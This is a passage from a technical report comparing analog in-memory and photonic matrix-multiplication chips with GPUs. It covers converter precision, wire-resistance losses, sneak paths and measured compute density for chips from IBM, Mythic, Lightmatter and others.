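The 3D NAND chip, from Narayanan's team at IBM and Micron, stores a weight in about 0.01 µm² of chip area, compared with 8 µm² in the 64-core chip. The memory is bonded to a separate logic die with up to 2,048 ADCs, so the 5 mm² is the area of the electronics. *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* (2022) had suggested stacking arrays and ADCs this way to save area. Stacking does save some, but the memory here is so small that the electronics determine the size of the chip. The team expects to shrink the electronics considerably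 by removing test features and simplifying the control logic.

### Getting by with fewer bits

A neural network rarely needs the sum at full precision. Gonugondla and colleagues note that 4 bits are generally enough for common image classifiers if training accounts for the lower precision. Designers can take advantage of this in several ways.

The simplest way to reduce an ADC's resolution is clipping, which limits its range to exclude sums that almost never occur. If 256 one-bit inputs and weights are each 1 half the time, the sum averages 64 with a standard deviation of about 7. Nearly all results fall within four standard deviations, between 36 and 92, so 6 bits are enough instead of 9. For 7-bit inputs and weights, Gonugondla and colleagues found that clipping at four standard deviations allowed an 8-bit ADC to replace one of 16 to 20 bits. Kavishwar and Shanbhag went further by aligning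 the ADC's steps with the values the sum can take. In a simulated 28 nm array with 256 rows, this needed 3 fewer bits than earlier methods and reduced the error.

Clipping saves less energy than one might expect from the lower bit count, because the remaining levels are no further apart than before. In the 256-row example, the energy formula gives 0.91 pJ for the clipped 6-bit conversion and 1.16 pJ for the full 9-bit one. Amplifying the signal first would help, but according to *SMART-AIMC* (2026), processing the signal before the ADC adds considerable noise.

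*RAELLA* describes another way to make the sums smaller. The compiler shifts the weights so that positive and negative products largely cancel, and chooses the slices separately for each layer. In simulation, 7-bit ADCs were enough without retraining, and the design needed up to 14 times fewer conversions than a comparable accelerator.

Noise-aware training adapts a network to analog hardware by adding random errors similar to the hardware's during training, so the network learns weights that tolerate them. Luquin and colleagues found that training with simple random noise protected language models well against ADC rounding but less well against voltage losses in the wires. The main drawback is the amount of training required. One recent family of models for analog hardware took billions of tokens to train, and an operator may not have access to suitable data.

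Charge-domain designs add the slices before conversion. Each cell puts its result on a small capacitor, and connecting the capacitors averages their charges. The 65 nm chip with the 3% ADC share combines all the bits of its 8-bit inputs and weights this way, so it needs only one 8-bit conversion per result, but it discards the lower bits of the sum. The capacitors also take up area. In simulations by Gonugondla and colleagues, making the capacitors nine times larger improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 12 decibels, equivalent to about two bits of precision.

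Some designs avoid part of the conversion. *Fuse and Mix* (2022) proposes applying the nonlinear step between layers to the analog signal, which in simulation saved about 65% of the energy for conversion and activation. But analog noise can then pass from one layer to the next, and the partial sums of a layer spread over several arrays must still be added. *SimSkip* keeps the ADC but skips some of its comparisons when successive values are similar, for a useful but modest net saving of about 27% of ADC energy.

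### Accurate inference without retraining

Karfakis and Gupta showed in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (November 2026) that existing models can tolerate low-precision ADCs without retraining. Their method subtracts each input's average value and adds its contribution back digitally. It also mixes the outputs with a fixed rotation, so that no single column of the array produces a very large value. For example, outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0 become three values of 4 and one of −4, so the ADC has to cover only half the range in each direction. Digital logic then reverses the rotation. A similar rotation of the inputs makes the stored weights more even, which reduces the effect of errors in the memory cells.

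They simulated 512×512 arrays one day after programming. With resistive memory and 6-bit ADCs, the results were:

| Model | Unmodified | With the method | Floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 37.4% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Phi-4 (language, 14 billion weights) | 27.0% | 72.2% | 74.4% |

Moving to 4-bit ADCs lowered accuracy by another 2.3 percentage points on average for image models and 3.0 for language models. The method was also nearly as accurate as noise-aware training. On phase-change memory, the image classifier ResNet-50 reached 73.7%, compared with 74.7% after retraining. The small language model Llama-3.2-1B reached 42.8%, compared with 45.5%. Small language models remained well below their floating-point accuracy, but larger ones did better, which is encouraging for frontier use.

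The extra digital work came to less than 1% of all operations. This strongly counters the objection that analog chips need either converters that take up a lot of area and power or extensive retraining. However, the results come from simulations, and resolution is given in effective bits, so a real ADC would need a somewhat higher nominal resolution. The attention mechanism's matrix products, which combine numbers that change with every input, still run on digital circuits.

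### Converters for optical arrays

Optical arrays need the same converters at much higher speeds. A 128×128 core at 10 GHz produces 1,280 billion results per second. Scaling imec's 16 nm ADC to that rate gives about 2.1 mm² and 2.9 W, which is small for a core that delivers 328 TOPS. But each conversion covers only as many MACs as the matrix has rows, so smaller arrays use more ADC energy per operation. In a 15×15 array, the limit that link budgets gave for 4-bit signals, the same ADCs would use about 0.08 pJ per operation, nearly nine times as much as in the 128×128 core.

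In a very large and fast array, the ADCs can take up more area than the array itself. Neurophos plans 1,000 outputs at 56 GHz from an array of 25 mm². At imec's 16 nm figures, the ADCs would take 93 mm² and 128 W. Including their area would reduce the density from 4,500 to about 950 TOPS/mm², still far above any GPU's. The ADCs would be even larger on a 28 nm process.

Designs that add up many products on the detector before reading it can use much slower ADCs. Their inputs still have to change at full speed, so they need fast DACs. Imec has demonstrated a DAC, developed for data-centre links, that produces 150 billion samples per second.

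## Wire resistance and leakage paths in analog arrays

A taller array shares each ADC among more weights, so designers would like columns with thousands of cells. Wire resistance usually limits columns to far fewer. Most published chips that compute in non-volatile memory have arrays of 256 to 1,024 rows.

### Voltage loss along a column

All the cells in a column feed their currents into one wire. A circuit at the bottom holds the wire at a fixed voltage, so ideally each cell's current depends only on its own input and weight. But the wire has resistance R, so a current I flowing through it produces a voltage difference I × R between the top and bottom. This leaves less voltage across the upper cells, a loss called IR drop.

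Suppose a column has N cells that each pass a current I, and the wire between neighbouring cells has resistance r. The lowest segment carries N × I, the next (N−1) × I, and the topmost only I. Adding up the losses gives r × I × N(N+1)/2. Since I is the read voltage divided by the cell resistance R:

worst-case drop ÷ read voltage ≈ (r ÷ R) × N² ÷ 2

Doubling the number of rows doubles both the current and the length of the wire, so the voltage drop quadruples. This quadratic estimate overstates large drops because cells that receive less voltage pass less current. The exact solution for identical cells leaves the farthest one with 1/cosh(N√(r/R)) of the read voltage, where N is the number of rows, r is the wire resistance between adjacent cells, and R is the resistance of each cell.

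*Scaling Effects of Transistor Leakage Current and IR Drop* (Chen and Indiveri, 2024) estimates r at 2.5 Ω on a 22 nm process. IBM's simulation toolkit, described in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (2023), assumes an r of 0.35 Ω and a minimum cell resistance of 200 kΩ. The table gives the voltage drop at the farthest cell when every cell is at its minimum resistance and every input is on.

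| Rows | 2.5 Ω wire, 100 kΩ cells: formula | Exact | 0.35 Ω wire, 200 kΩ cells: formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20% | 17% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 82% | 48% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 1,024 | over 100% | 99% | 92% | 52% |

For comparison, one step of an 8-bit number is 0.4% of the full range. The column's total current falls by less than the losses in the table, because the cells near the bottom lose little current. With the 2.5 Ω wire, the total falls by 12% at 128 rows and 33% at 256.

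In many designs an input of zero disconnects its cell, so the voltage loss changes with the data and is harder to correct than a constant loss. In the 256-row column with 2.5 Ω wires, the farthest cell loses 0.6% of its voltage when it is the only active cell and 48% when all cells are active. The same weight therefore contributes nearly twice as much to the output in the first case as in the second.

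Wire-resistance limits from circuits that read only a few cells at a time can't be applied to matrix multiplication, which reads many cells at once. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Limits of Memristor-Based Routers for Asynchronous Neuromorphic Systems*, found wire resistance negligible below 512 rows for cells above 10 kΩ, but their array routes occasional pulses.

### Effects on accuracy

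Real networks rarely approach the worst case, because most of their weights are near zero. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, simulated the image classifier ResNet-50 with each weight stored as the difference between two cells. The average cell had 1.95% of the maximum conductance. Even with 1,152 rows, the average column current was a few times the maximum current of a single cell.

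Accuracy barely changed as long as the wire resistance per cell was at most 1/100,000 of the minimum cell resistance. At that ratio, the farthest of 1,152 cells would receive about 5% of its voltage in the worst-case calculation. The small change in accuracy is the best argument that arrays of around 1,000 rows are practical.

Sensitivity to wire resistance depends on how the weights are stored. Adding a fixed offset to make every weight positive puts a weight of zero in the middle of the conductance range, where it passes a substantial current. This made the network more than 100 times as sensitive to wire resistance as storing each weight as a pair of conductances. Pairs also help because the voltage drop along the wires lowers both currents, so part of the error cancels in the subtraction.

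The evidence for language models is less reassuring. Luquin and colleagues simulated a 512-row column and found that circuit errors, mostly from IR drop, amounted to 2.5% of the spread of correct results. When they raised the wire resistance as much as tenfold without correction, the accuracy of two small language models, BERT and ALBERT, fell towards 50%, the score expected from guessing on that test.

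*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) reports that networks trained for analog hardware tolerated more than a tenfold increase in IR drop. But the paper's simplified model underestimated the drop by roughly a factor of five, so the real margin may be only about twofold.

Networks that stay analog from one layer to the next are much more sensitive to wire parasitics. In *Interconnect Parasitics and Partitioning in Fully-Analog In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Amin, Elbtity and Zand (2022) simulated a small, fully analog digit classifier. Its accuracy was 91.7% with 32×32 arrays, 84.2% with 64×64 arrays and only 15.4% with 128×128 arrays, compared with 10% for random guessing. Splitting the layers across more 32×32 arrays than were needed to hold them raised accuracy to 94.8%, close to the 97% of a digital version, but used about four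 times as much power as the 128×128 arrays.

Signal processing also needs fairly small arrays. In *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform*, Tatidis, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) simulated the transform that separates a radio signal into frequencies. With 40 kΩ resistive memory, they needed tiles of 64 rows to keep the noise below a tenth of the signal's amplitude. With a ferroelectric device of about 830 MΩ, tiles of 256 rows worked about as well as smaller ones.

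### Array sizes in published chips

Narayanan and colleagues list the array sizes of several fabricated chips, along with their measured errors relative to the largest output.

| Memory | Logic process | Array size (weights) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory | 14 nm | 512×512 | 7.4% |
| Phase-change memory, 64 cores | 14 nm | 256×256 | 2.7% |
| 3D NAND flash | 14 nm | 512×256 | 4.1% |
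| Resistive memory | 65 nm | 256×64 | about 7% |
| NOR flash | 40 nm | 1,024×1,024 | not given |

The smaller of the two phase-change arrays is more accurate, as expected from IR drop. But array size is not the only factor. The errors also include the effects of imprecise programming and ADC rounding, and the small resistive array is no more accurate than the large phase-change one.

### Why older nodes can help

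The resistance of a wire is its resistivity times its length, divided by the product of its width and thickness. If a newer process halves all three dimensions, the resistance per cell doubles.

Resistivity also rises in very thin wires. Electrons in copper travel about 39 nm between collisions, so in a wire of similar width they often hit its surfaces and the boundaries between crystal grains. By the formulas Amin and colleagues use, copper has about 1.5 times its normal resistivity in a wire 100 nm wide and 3.6 times in one 20 nm wide. These are roughly the widths of the finest wires on 65 nm and 7 nm processes. Together with the change in dimensions, this makes the resistance per cell about 12 times higher at 7 nm than at 65 nm.

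Voltage loss looks even worse for the smallest cells. *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021) gives an expected wire resistance of about 92 Ω at a feature size of 5 nm. At that resistance, even a 32-row column of 100 kΩ cells could lose a third of the voltage at its far end.

The 40 nm flash memory in the Sandia study has a wire resistance of about 0.6 Ω per cell, inferred from the study's stated resistance ratio and cell current. This is a quarter of the 22 nm estimate, so a factory limited to mature nodes has an advantage in wire resistance, although designers on newer nodes can partly compensate by using the wider wires in a chip's upper layers. That may be why IBM's toolkit uses a value of only 0.35 Ω, even though IBM builds its phase-change chips at 14 nm.

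### Sneak paths

A sneak path is an unwanted route for current through neighbouring cells. Unlike IR drop, it would exist even if the wires had no resistance.

A controller can read one cell in a 2×2 array by applying a voltage to its row and measuring the current in its column. Current can also reach that column by passing through the other cell in the row, then the diagonally opposite cell, then the remaining cell. If the target cell is 1 MΩ and the other three are 100 kΩ each, this second path has a resistance of 300 kΩ. The combined resistance of the two paths is about 230 kΩ, so the target's conductance appears to be more than four times its actual value.

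Larger arrays have many more sneak paths. According to *Ternary Memristive Logic* (2026), these paths become the main source of read errors beyond about 100 cells. *On Resistive Memories* (2019) describes a 512×512 array without selectors in which the read currents of high-resistance and low-resistance cells overlapped completely.

Sneak paths affect matrix multiplication much less than they affect reads of single cells, because the circuits hold every row and column at a set voltage. But the controller still has to program and check the cells individually, which it can't do accurately without isolating them.

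The usual solution is a transistor in series with each memory element, which disconnects the cells in unselected rows. *Ternary Memristive Logic* states that all commercial products use this arrangement. It makes each cell larger because the transistor must carry the large programming current. The transistor in Chen and Indiveri's 22 nm model is 210 nm wide and 40 nm long. Its channel alone covers 8,400 nm², whereas an entire cell without a transistor would cover 6,400 nm² with an 80 nm wire pitch.

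A diode or a two-terminal selector can sit on top of the memory element and take up little or no extra area, but its current isn't proportional to voltage, which distorts analog multiplication. *Current Should Not Sneak* (2026) instead proposes storing data in codes that avoid the most harmful patterns of cells. This approach suits ordinary memory better than neural network weights, whose pattern the designer can't choose freely.

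### Reducing IR drop

The most direct way to reduce IR drop is to raise the cell resistance. *A Co-design view of Compute in-Memory with Non-Volatile Elements for Neural Networks* reports minimal IR drop for cells of 100 to 200 kΩ in arrays of 64×64 or 128×128. But higher resistance weakens the current, which then takes longer to measure. In simulations by Tatidis and colleagues, a ferroelectric device took 19.9 nanoseconds to read, compared with 0.14 nanoseconds for resistive memory at the same read noise. The slower read hardly mattered in their design, because the ADC took about 150 nanoseconds.

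Transistor leakage sets an upper limit on cell resistance. At 22 nm, each switched-off transistor leaks about 40 picoamperes, so 1,024 rows leak about 41 nanoamperes in total. That is about twice the 20 nanoamperes that a 10 MΩ cell passes when read at 0.2 V. For reading single cells, Chen and Indiveri found that the best minimum resistance was between 20 and 150 kΩ. Leakage is higher at newer nodes, which gives older nodes another small advantage.

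Wider wires have less resistance but can make the cells larger. Designers can also connect the circuits to both ends of a wire, which *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning* (2023) calls double biasing. Each half of a column then behaves like a column half as long, which cuts a small voltage drop to a quarter. In the 256-row example, the worst loss would fall from 48% to 17% and move to the middle of the column. Double biasing requires a second set of circuits or a thick return wire.

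Software can correct part of the error. Luquin and colleagues ran sample inputs through their simulated arrays and calculated one scale factor and one shift for each column. This restored much of the lost accuracy and needed no additional stored parameters, because digital logic already rescales each output. But the correction accounts only for the average loss, and the loss still varies from input to input.

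*Defects Mitigation in Resistive Crossbars for Analog Vector Matrix Multiplication* (2019) describes choosing the conductances so that each cell carries the same current in the real array as it would in an ideal one. In principle, this correction can work for every input if the cells stay connected and behave like ordinary resistors. If inputs switch cells on and off, the correction needed depends on the data.

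Charge-based cells largely avoid IR drop because no current flows once the charges on their capacitors have evened out. Wire resistance only slows settling. With 1 femtofarad per cell and 2.5 Ω wires, a 256-row column would settle to 8-bit accuracy in under half a nanosecond. The drawback is the area taken up by the capacitors and, in most designs, by the SRAM cells that hold the weights.

### The density cost of smaller tiles

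The most reliable remedy is to split a matrix into smaller tiles, but this requires more converters. If every column has its own ADC, a 1,024×1,024 matrix needs 1,024 ADCs as a single array, 4,096 as 256×256 tiles, and 8,192 as 128×128 tiles. With 128-row tiles, digital circuits must also add eight partial sums for each output. Burr and Tsai (2025), in *NIMA*, propose doing this in a dedicated accumulation unit at the edge of each array.

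The Sandia study estimated the cost for a 1,152×256 matrix in 40 nm flash memory, with 8-bit ADCs throughout:

| | 1,152-row array | 144-row arrays |
|---|---|---|
| Core area | 0.24 mm² | 1.30 mm² |
| Weights per mm² | 1.2 million | 0.23 million |
| Energy per operation | 8.4 fJ | 43.3 fJ |

Both cores perform the same multiplication in about the same time, so shorter arrays cut compute density by a factor of about 5.4. The areas are sums of circuit blocks rather than measurements of a finished layout. The density loss could be smaller in designs that need the full precision of each sum, because an array with an eighth as many rows needs three fewer ADC bits.

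## Measured compute density of finished chips against GPUs

The measured density of a finished chip reflects the combined effects of optical loss, converter area, wire resistance and heat. Few photonic or analog chips are complete enough to compare with a GPU. None of those matches an H100 in full-chip throughput per square millimetre, but several analog chips use less energy per operation.

### Photonic processors

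The most capable photonic processor so far is Lightmatter's, described in *Nature* in 2025. Its package holds four photonic cores, each with a 128×128 array, and two 12 nm control chips. The arrays deliver 65.5 TOPS, which implies a clock rate of 500 MHz. The four cores cover 1,398 mm² (349 mm² each), so the density is 0.047 TOPS/mm². *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra et al., 2025) gives the same figure. The H100, at 2.4 TOPS/mm², is about 50 times as dense.

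Even 0.047 TOPS/mm² overstates the compute density, because it leaves out the control chips and the lasers. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the package contains 50 billion transistors. These would take up about 510 mm² at the H100's transistor density, and more at 12 nm, where transistors are larger. If most of them are on the control chips, the compute density over all six chips is below 0.034 TOPS/mm². The package has more than 60% as many transistors as an H100 but about 3% of its 8-bit throughput.

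The processor draws 78 W of electrical power and uses 1.6 W of light. Counting only the electrical power, its efficiency is about 0.84 TOPS/W, compared with 2.8 TOPS/W for an H100. If the 78 W doesn't include the lasers, and they are 10% efficient, they draw another 16 W and the processor's efficiency falls to 0.70 TOPS/W.

The 65.5 TOPS are in a 16-bit format called adaptive block floating point, in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor. For example, a block containing 800, 40 and −200 becomes 1, 0.05 and −0.25 with a scale of 800. The optics work on the scaled values at limited precision, and digital logic restores the scale afterwards. An amplifier can also enlarge the analog sum before it reaches the ADC. A sum that fills 1% of an 8-bit ADC's range covers fewer than three of its 256 levels, but with a gain of four it covers about ten. However, the largest sums may then exceed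 the range.

The 16-bit label therefore describes the data format more than the precision of the optics. Taking it at face value would mean comparing against the H100's 16-bit throughput, which is half its 8-bit throughput. The gap would then shrink to about 26 times in density and 1.7 times in efficiency.

Lightmatter ran image classifiers, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games on its photonic processor without retraining them. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResNet-18 kept 97.8% of its 32-bit digital accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. If the digital version classified 95% of the images correctly, the photonic one would get about 93% right. This is good evidence that photonic hardware can run ordinary networks, although these networks are tiny by frontier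 standards. Lightmatter presents the processor as research and says the company is now fully committed to optical links between chips.

Lightelligence designed its PACE processor for speed on a narrower task and released it in 2021. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, by Hua, Divita and colleagues, gave the details in 2025. A 64×64 optical array sits beside a 28 nm control chip, runs at up to 1 GHz and completes a cycle in as little as 3 nanoseconds. At 1 GHz the array would perform 8.2 TOPS, but each input is only one bit. Liu and colleagues, who work at Lightelligence, put PACE's average accuracy at 7.61 bits, which it maintains with correction tables and temperature control.

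PACE solves Ising problems, which assign one of two values to each of many variables so that they conflict as little as possible. The chip multiplies the current values by a matrix of interactions, compares each result with a threshold to get new values, and repeats until they settle. Each step depends on the previous one, so a short cycle matters more than high throughput. At one step every 3 nanoseconds, the array performs only 2.7 TOPS.

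Dumé reports that PACE solves an Ising problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. But 5 nanoseconds is only long enough for one complete cycle, so it is probably the time for a single step. Liu and colleagues put the advantage over commercial GPUs at two orders of magnitude.

The newer PACE 2, a plug-in card from 2025, has a 128×128 optical array. Lightelligence's *PACE 2* lists a peak of 32 TOPS for the optical part at 1 GHz with 4-bit inputs, and another 32 TOPS for the digital circuits. About 62 of the optical arrays would match one H100's peak throughput, though at lower precision. If the optical core were as large as one of Lightmatter's cores, its density would be about 0.09 TOPS/mm².

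*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller processor, with nine inputs and three outputs, that a team at Heidelberg University built into a standard server rack. Its reported throughput is 27 billion MACs per second, or 0.054 TOPS. At a projected 2.5 W, that is 0.022 TOPS/W, about 1/130 of an H100's efficiency. Most of the power goes to converters and amplifiers, so a larger array should be more efficient.

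The Heidelberg processor's results have an average error of 19.4% in a single pass. Averaging four passes reduces this to 10.9% but cuts throughput to a quarter. With further averaging, the error levels off near 3%. The processor recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits with four passes and about 91% with one. On a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 images, it reached only 72%. The last layer of that network has 8,192 inputs, so the processor had to split each sum into more than 900 parts. Random errors partly cancel when digital logic adds the parts, but systematic errors accumulate.

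### Analog memory chips

IBM has measured much higher densities with phase-change memory on a 14 nm process. Its HERMES core, a single array published in 2022, reaches 1.59 TOPS/mm². The chip in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* delivers 63.1 TOPS. That is 1.55 TOPS/mm² over the 40.6 mm² that performs the multiplication (0.635 mm² per core), but 0.44 TOPS/mm² over the whole 144 mm² chip.

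The 63.1 TOPS figure also requires a fast mode that reads positive and negative values together. A more precise mode reads them in four separate steps and reaches 16.1 TOPS. IBM ran all its accuracy tests in the precise mode. After noise-aware training, the network classified 92.81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly on the chip, compared with 93.67% in software. Full-chip density in the precise mode is 0.11 TOPS/mm², about a fourteenth of the headline figure and a twenty-second of the H100's density.

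Efficiency falls from 9.76 TOPS/W in the fast mode to 2.48 in the precise one, slightly below the H100. Both figures exclude the digital steps that follow the multiplication. With those steps included, processing one input to a layer of the image classifier took 1.51 microjoules for about 0.9 million operations, or 0.6 TOPS/W. The digital circuits use 16-bit floating-point numbers, so simpler integer circuits could recover some of the loss.

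Mythic's M1076, a commercial chip with flash memory, is a better test of mature nodes because it is made on a 40 nm process. Mythic's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022) advertises up to 25 TOPS at 3 to 4 W, while IBM's paper lists 16.6 TOPS and 5.2 TOPS/W for the same chip. Over the chip's 190 mm² area, those throughputs give 0.13 and 0.087 TOPS/mm².

The M1076 stores 19 times as many weights as IBM's chip but uses each far less often. It has 19,456 ADCs, according to IEEE's *Feed Your Mind*, so every four columns share one. At 16.6 TOPS, an array needs nearly 10 microseconds per matrix-vector multiplication, compared with 133 nanoseconds in IBM's fast mode.

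Even so, the M1076 uses only about half as much energy per operation as the H100. AIwire's *Mythic AI Targets the Edge AI Market* (2021) describes a planned card with 16 M1076 chips that would deliver 400 TOPS at 75 W. Five such cards would match the H100's 8-bit throughput at a little over half its power, but with almost 19 times as much silicon. The H100's power figure also includes its external memory, which the M1076 doesn't have.

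The IBM paper lists three more analog chips, on 22, 40 and 130 nm processes. Their full-chip densities are only 0.005 to 0.026 TOPS/mm², roughly 90 to 500 times lower than the H100's, but they reach 15.6 to 20.5 TOPS/W. A 16 nm chip that computes in SRAM does better on both measures, with 11.8 TOPS on 25 mm² and 121 TOPS/W at 4-bit precision, nearly ten times the 4-bit efficiency of NVIDIA's B300. Its main drawback is that it holds only 1.2 million weights and has to fetch the rest from outside the chip, which takes additional energy.

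The newest comparable product is the EN100, also a 16 nm chip. EnCharge AI specifies more than 200 TOPS for a laptop card that draws up to 8.25 W, or about 24 TOPS/W. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) describes the 200 TOPS as a target. The card's memory supplies up to 68 gigabytes per second, so the chip must perform about 2,900 operations per byte loaded to reach 200 TOPS. An H100 needs about 600 to reach its peak throughput. The EN100's compute density can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include its die area.

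TetraMem, which stores weights in resistive memory, has sent its 12 nm MLX300 design to the factory. The chip's efficiency target is 50 to 80 TOPS/W (Peddie, 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). Shilov (2026), in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, reports that an experimental chip from TetraMem, SK hynix and the University of Southern California achieved promising efficiency but did not demonstrate its full potential. TetraMem's move from 22 nm in its previous product to 12 nm suggests that analog designers still gain from newer nodes, which makes their best chips less useful to a country limited to 28 nm.

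### Built chips beside GPUs

The table compares the main chips with two GPUs. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Chip and year | Process (array / control) | Arrays | Precision | TOPS | Area | Power | Core-only TOPS/mm² | Full-chip TOPS/mm² | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | – / 12 nm | 4 of 128×128 | 16-bit block floating point | 65.5 | 1,398 mm² (cores) | 78 W | 0.047 | – | 0.84 |
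| PACE, 2021 | – / 28 nm | 64×64 | 1-bit inputs | 8.2 (calculated) | – | – | – | – | – |
| PACE 2, 2025 | – | 128×128 | 4-bit inputs | 32 (optical part) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Heidelberg, 2026 | silicon photonics / separate electronics | 9×3 | 19% error | 0.054 | – | 2.5 W (projected) | – | – | 0.022 |
| HERMES core, 2022 | 14 nm | 256×256 | – | – | – | – | 1.59 | – | – |
| IBM 64-core, 2022, fast mode | 14 nm | 64 of 256×256 | 8-bit inputs and outputs | 63.1 | 144 mm² | 6.5 W | 1.55 | 0.44 | 9.76 |
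| IBM 64-core, 2022, precise mode | 14 nm | 64 of 256×256 | 8-bit inputs and outputs | 16.1 | 144 mm² | 6.5 W | 0.40 | 0.11 | 2.48 |
| Mythic M1076, 2021 | 40 nm | 76 of 1,024×1,024 | 8-bit inputs and outputs | 16.6 | 190 mm² | 3.2 W | – | 0.087 | 5.2 |
| SRAM chip, 2022 | 16 nm | 16 of 1,152×256 | 4-bit inputs and weights | 11.8 | 25 mm² | 0.1 W | 2.67 | 0.47 | 121 |
| NVIDIA H100, 2022 | 4 nm | digital | 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 814 mm² | 700 W | – | 2.4 | 2.8 |
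| NVIDIA B200, 2024 | 4 nm | digital | 8-bit, dense | 4,500 | at most 1,716 mm² | 1,000 W | – | at least 2.6 | 4.5 |

The B200's area is an upper bound that assumes each of its two dies is 858 mm², the most the patterning equipment can expose at once. NVIDIA's H200 has the same 8-bit throughput and power rating as the H100. The homodyne processor is absent because its largest parallel test drove only 8×8 of its units.

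The two analog chips closest to the H100 in full-chip compute density are about five times less dense, and both use 14 or 16 nm processes. The M1076, the densest of the mature-node chips, is 28 times less dense than the H100 based on IBM's throughput figure. Lightmatter's is the only measured density for photonics.

### How counting changes the result

The surrounding electronics can reduce a photonic density figure by more than an order of magnitude. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues calculate the area of an N×N photonic processor as:

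area = N × interface area per channel + N² × area per weight

The interface includes a DAC, a modulator, a laser, a detector, an amplifier and an ADC. Together they take up an estimated 0.33 mm² per channel at 1 GHz and 0.46 mm² at 10 GHz. In a 32×32 optical crossbar at 10 GHz with compact weights of 500 µm² each, the weights cover 0.5 mm², so the core-only density is 40 TOPS/mm². Adding the interface increases the area to about 15 mm² and reduces the density to 1.3 TOPS/mm². At 1 GHz, the same crossbar with its interface would reach only 0.19 TOPS/mm².

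Their comparison table isn't fully consistent about area either. It gives 1.55 TOPS/mm² for IBM's 64-core chip and 0.047 for Lightmatter's processor, a ratio of 33. But the IBM figure uses only the area of the cores' multiplying parts, while the Lightmatter figure uses the area of whole photonic dies. With IBM's full chip area, the ratio falls to about 9 in the fast read mode and 2.4 in the precise one. Most of the apparent advantage of analog memory over photonics between these two chips therefore comes from the choice of area and read mode.

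IBM's claim of more than 15 times the compute density of earlier resistive-memory chips has a similar problem. Its figure of 0.40 TOPS/mm² covers only the cores, while the 0.026 given for the best earlier chip matches that chip's throughput divided by its total area. When both figures cover the full chip, IBM's advantage is about fourfold.

Published comparisons sometimes mix chips with packages or circuit boards. All About Circuits compared an area of 360 mm² for the M1076 with 8,700 mm² for NVIDIA's Xavier AGX. The first figure matches the 19 × 19 mm package of Mythic's previous chip, and the second is the size of a complete module with memory and power circuits. The Xavier die is about 350 mm² and delivers 32 TOPS, or around 0.09 TOPS/mm², which is about the same density as the M1076's.

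*Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware* (Natalino, Li and colleagues, 2024) plots GPUs beside small demonstrations and projected designs, and concludes that analog and photonic devices excel in density, at least as proofs of concept. Mythic's chip appears in the throughput and efficiency charts but not in the density chart, where it would have weakened the conclusion.

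Number formats also distort comparisons with GPUs. The 2025 case study assumes 8-bit inputs and outputs, but sets the noise so that the result is only as accurate as a digital calculation with 4-bit weights. IBM's measured accuracy is equivalent to weights of about 3 to 4 bits. Comparing such chips with a GPU's 8-bit throughput therefore favours the analog chips, since newer GPUs run much faster with 4-bit numbers. Meyer and colleagues err in the GPU's favour by comparing their processor with the H200's sparse throughput, which doubles the GPU's apparent efficiency.

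### Latency

Finished photonic chips have an advantage in latency, the time from input to result. A digital matrix unit usually passes numbers through many stages over multiple clock cycles, while an optical array performs the whole matrix multiplication as light crosses it. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate a latency of 1 to 10 nanoseconds for Lightmatter's processor, depending on its ADCs, and 127 nanoseconds for IBM's chip. Lightelligence lists 0.2 nanoseconds for the optical part of PACE 2, but the converters and control circuits add to the total latency.

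Low latency is most useful when each step needs the result of the previous one and the weights stay the same. Meyer and colleagues give the example of recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Lightelligence markets PACE 2 for uses including high-frequency trading, and the company's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2026) reports lower latency than commercial GPUs in specific algorithms.

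Large AI models benefit less, because their weights don't fit into one array. The Heidelberg processor takes 62 milliseconds to load all 27 weights, and it could process 62 million input vectors in that time. Meyer and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the control electronics, so a better controller could shorten it considerably. For training and large-scale inference, though, operators can process many inputs together, so total throughput matters more than the delay of a single multiplication.

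### Room for improvement

The measured densities are not physical limits. PACE is a 2021 product built for latency, and Lightmatter's processor was mainly a demonstration of accuracy and integration. In theory, Lightmatter could close its fiftyfold gap with the H100 by running the arrays ten times faster and sending five wavelengths through each one. The company expects additional wavelengths to increase density dramatically. But both changes would take up more area, because each wavelength needs its own modulators and detectors, and faster arrays need faster ADCs. In the 2025 case study, a 10 GHz ADC takes up three times the area of a 1 GHz one.

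Heat would also be a problem. At 0.84 TOPS/W, a chip with the compute density of an H100 would produce about 2.9 W of heat per square millimetre, more than three times as much as the H100. Even if its parts shrank enough to reach that density, a photonic processor would therefore have to become several times more efficient.

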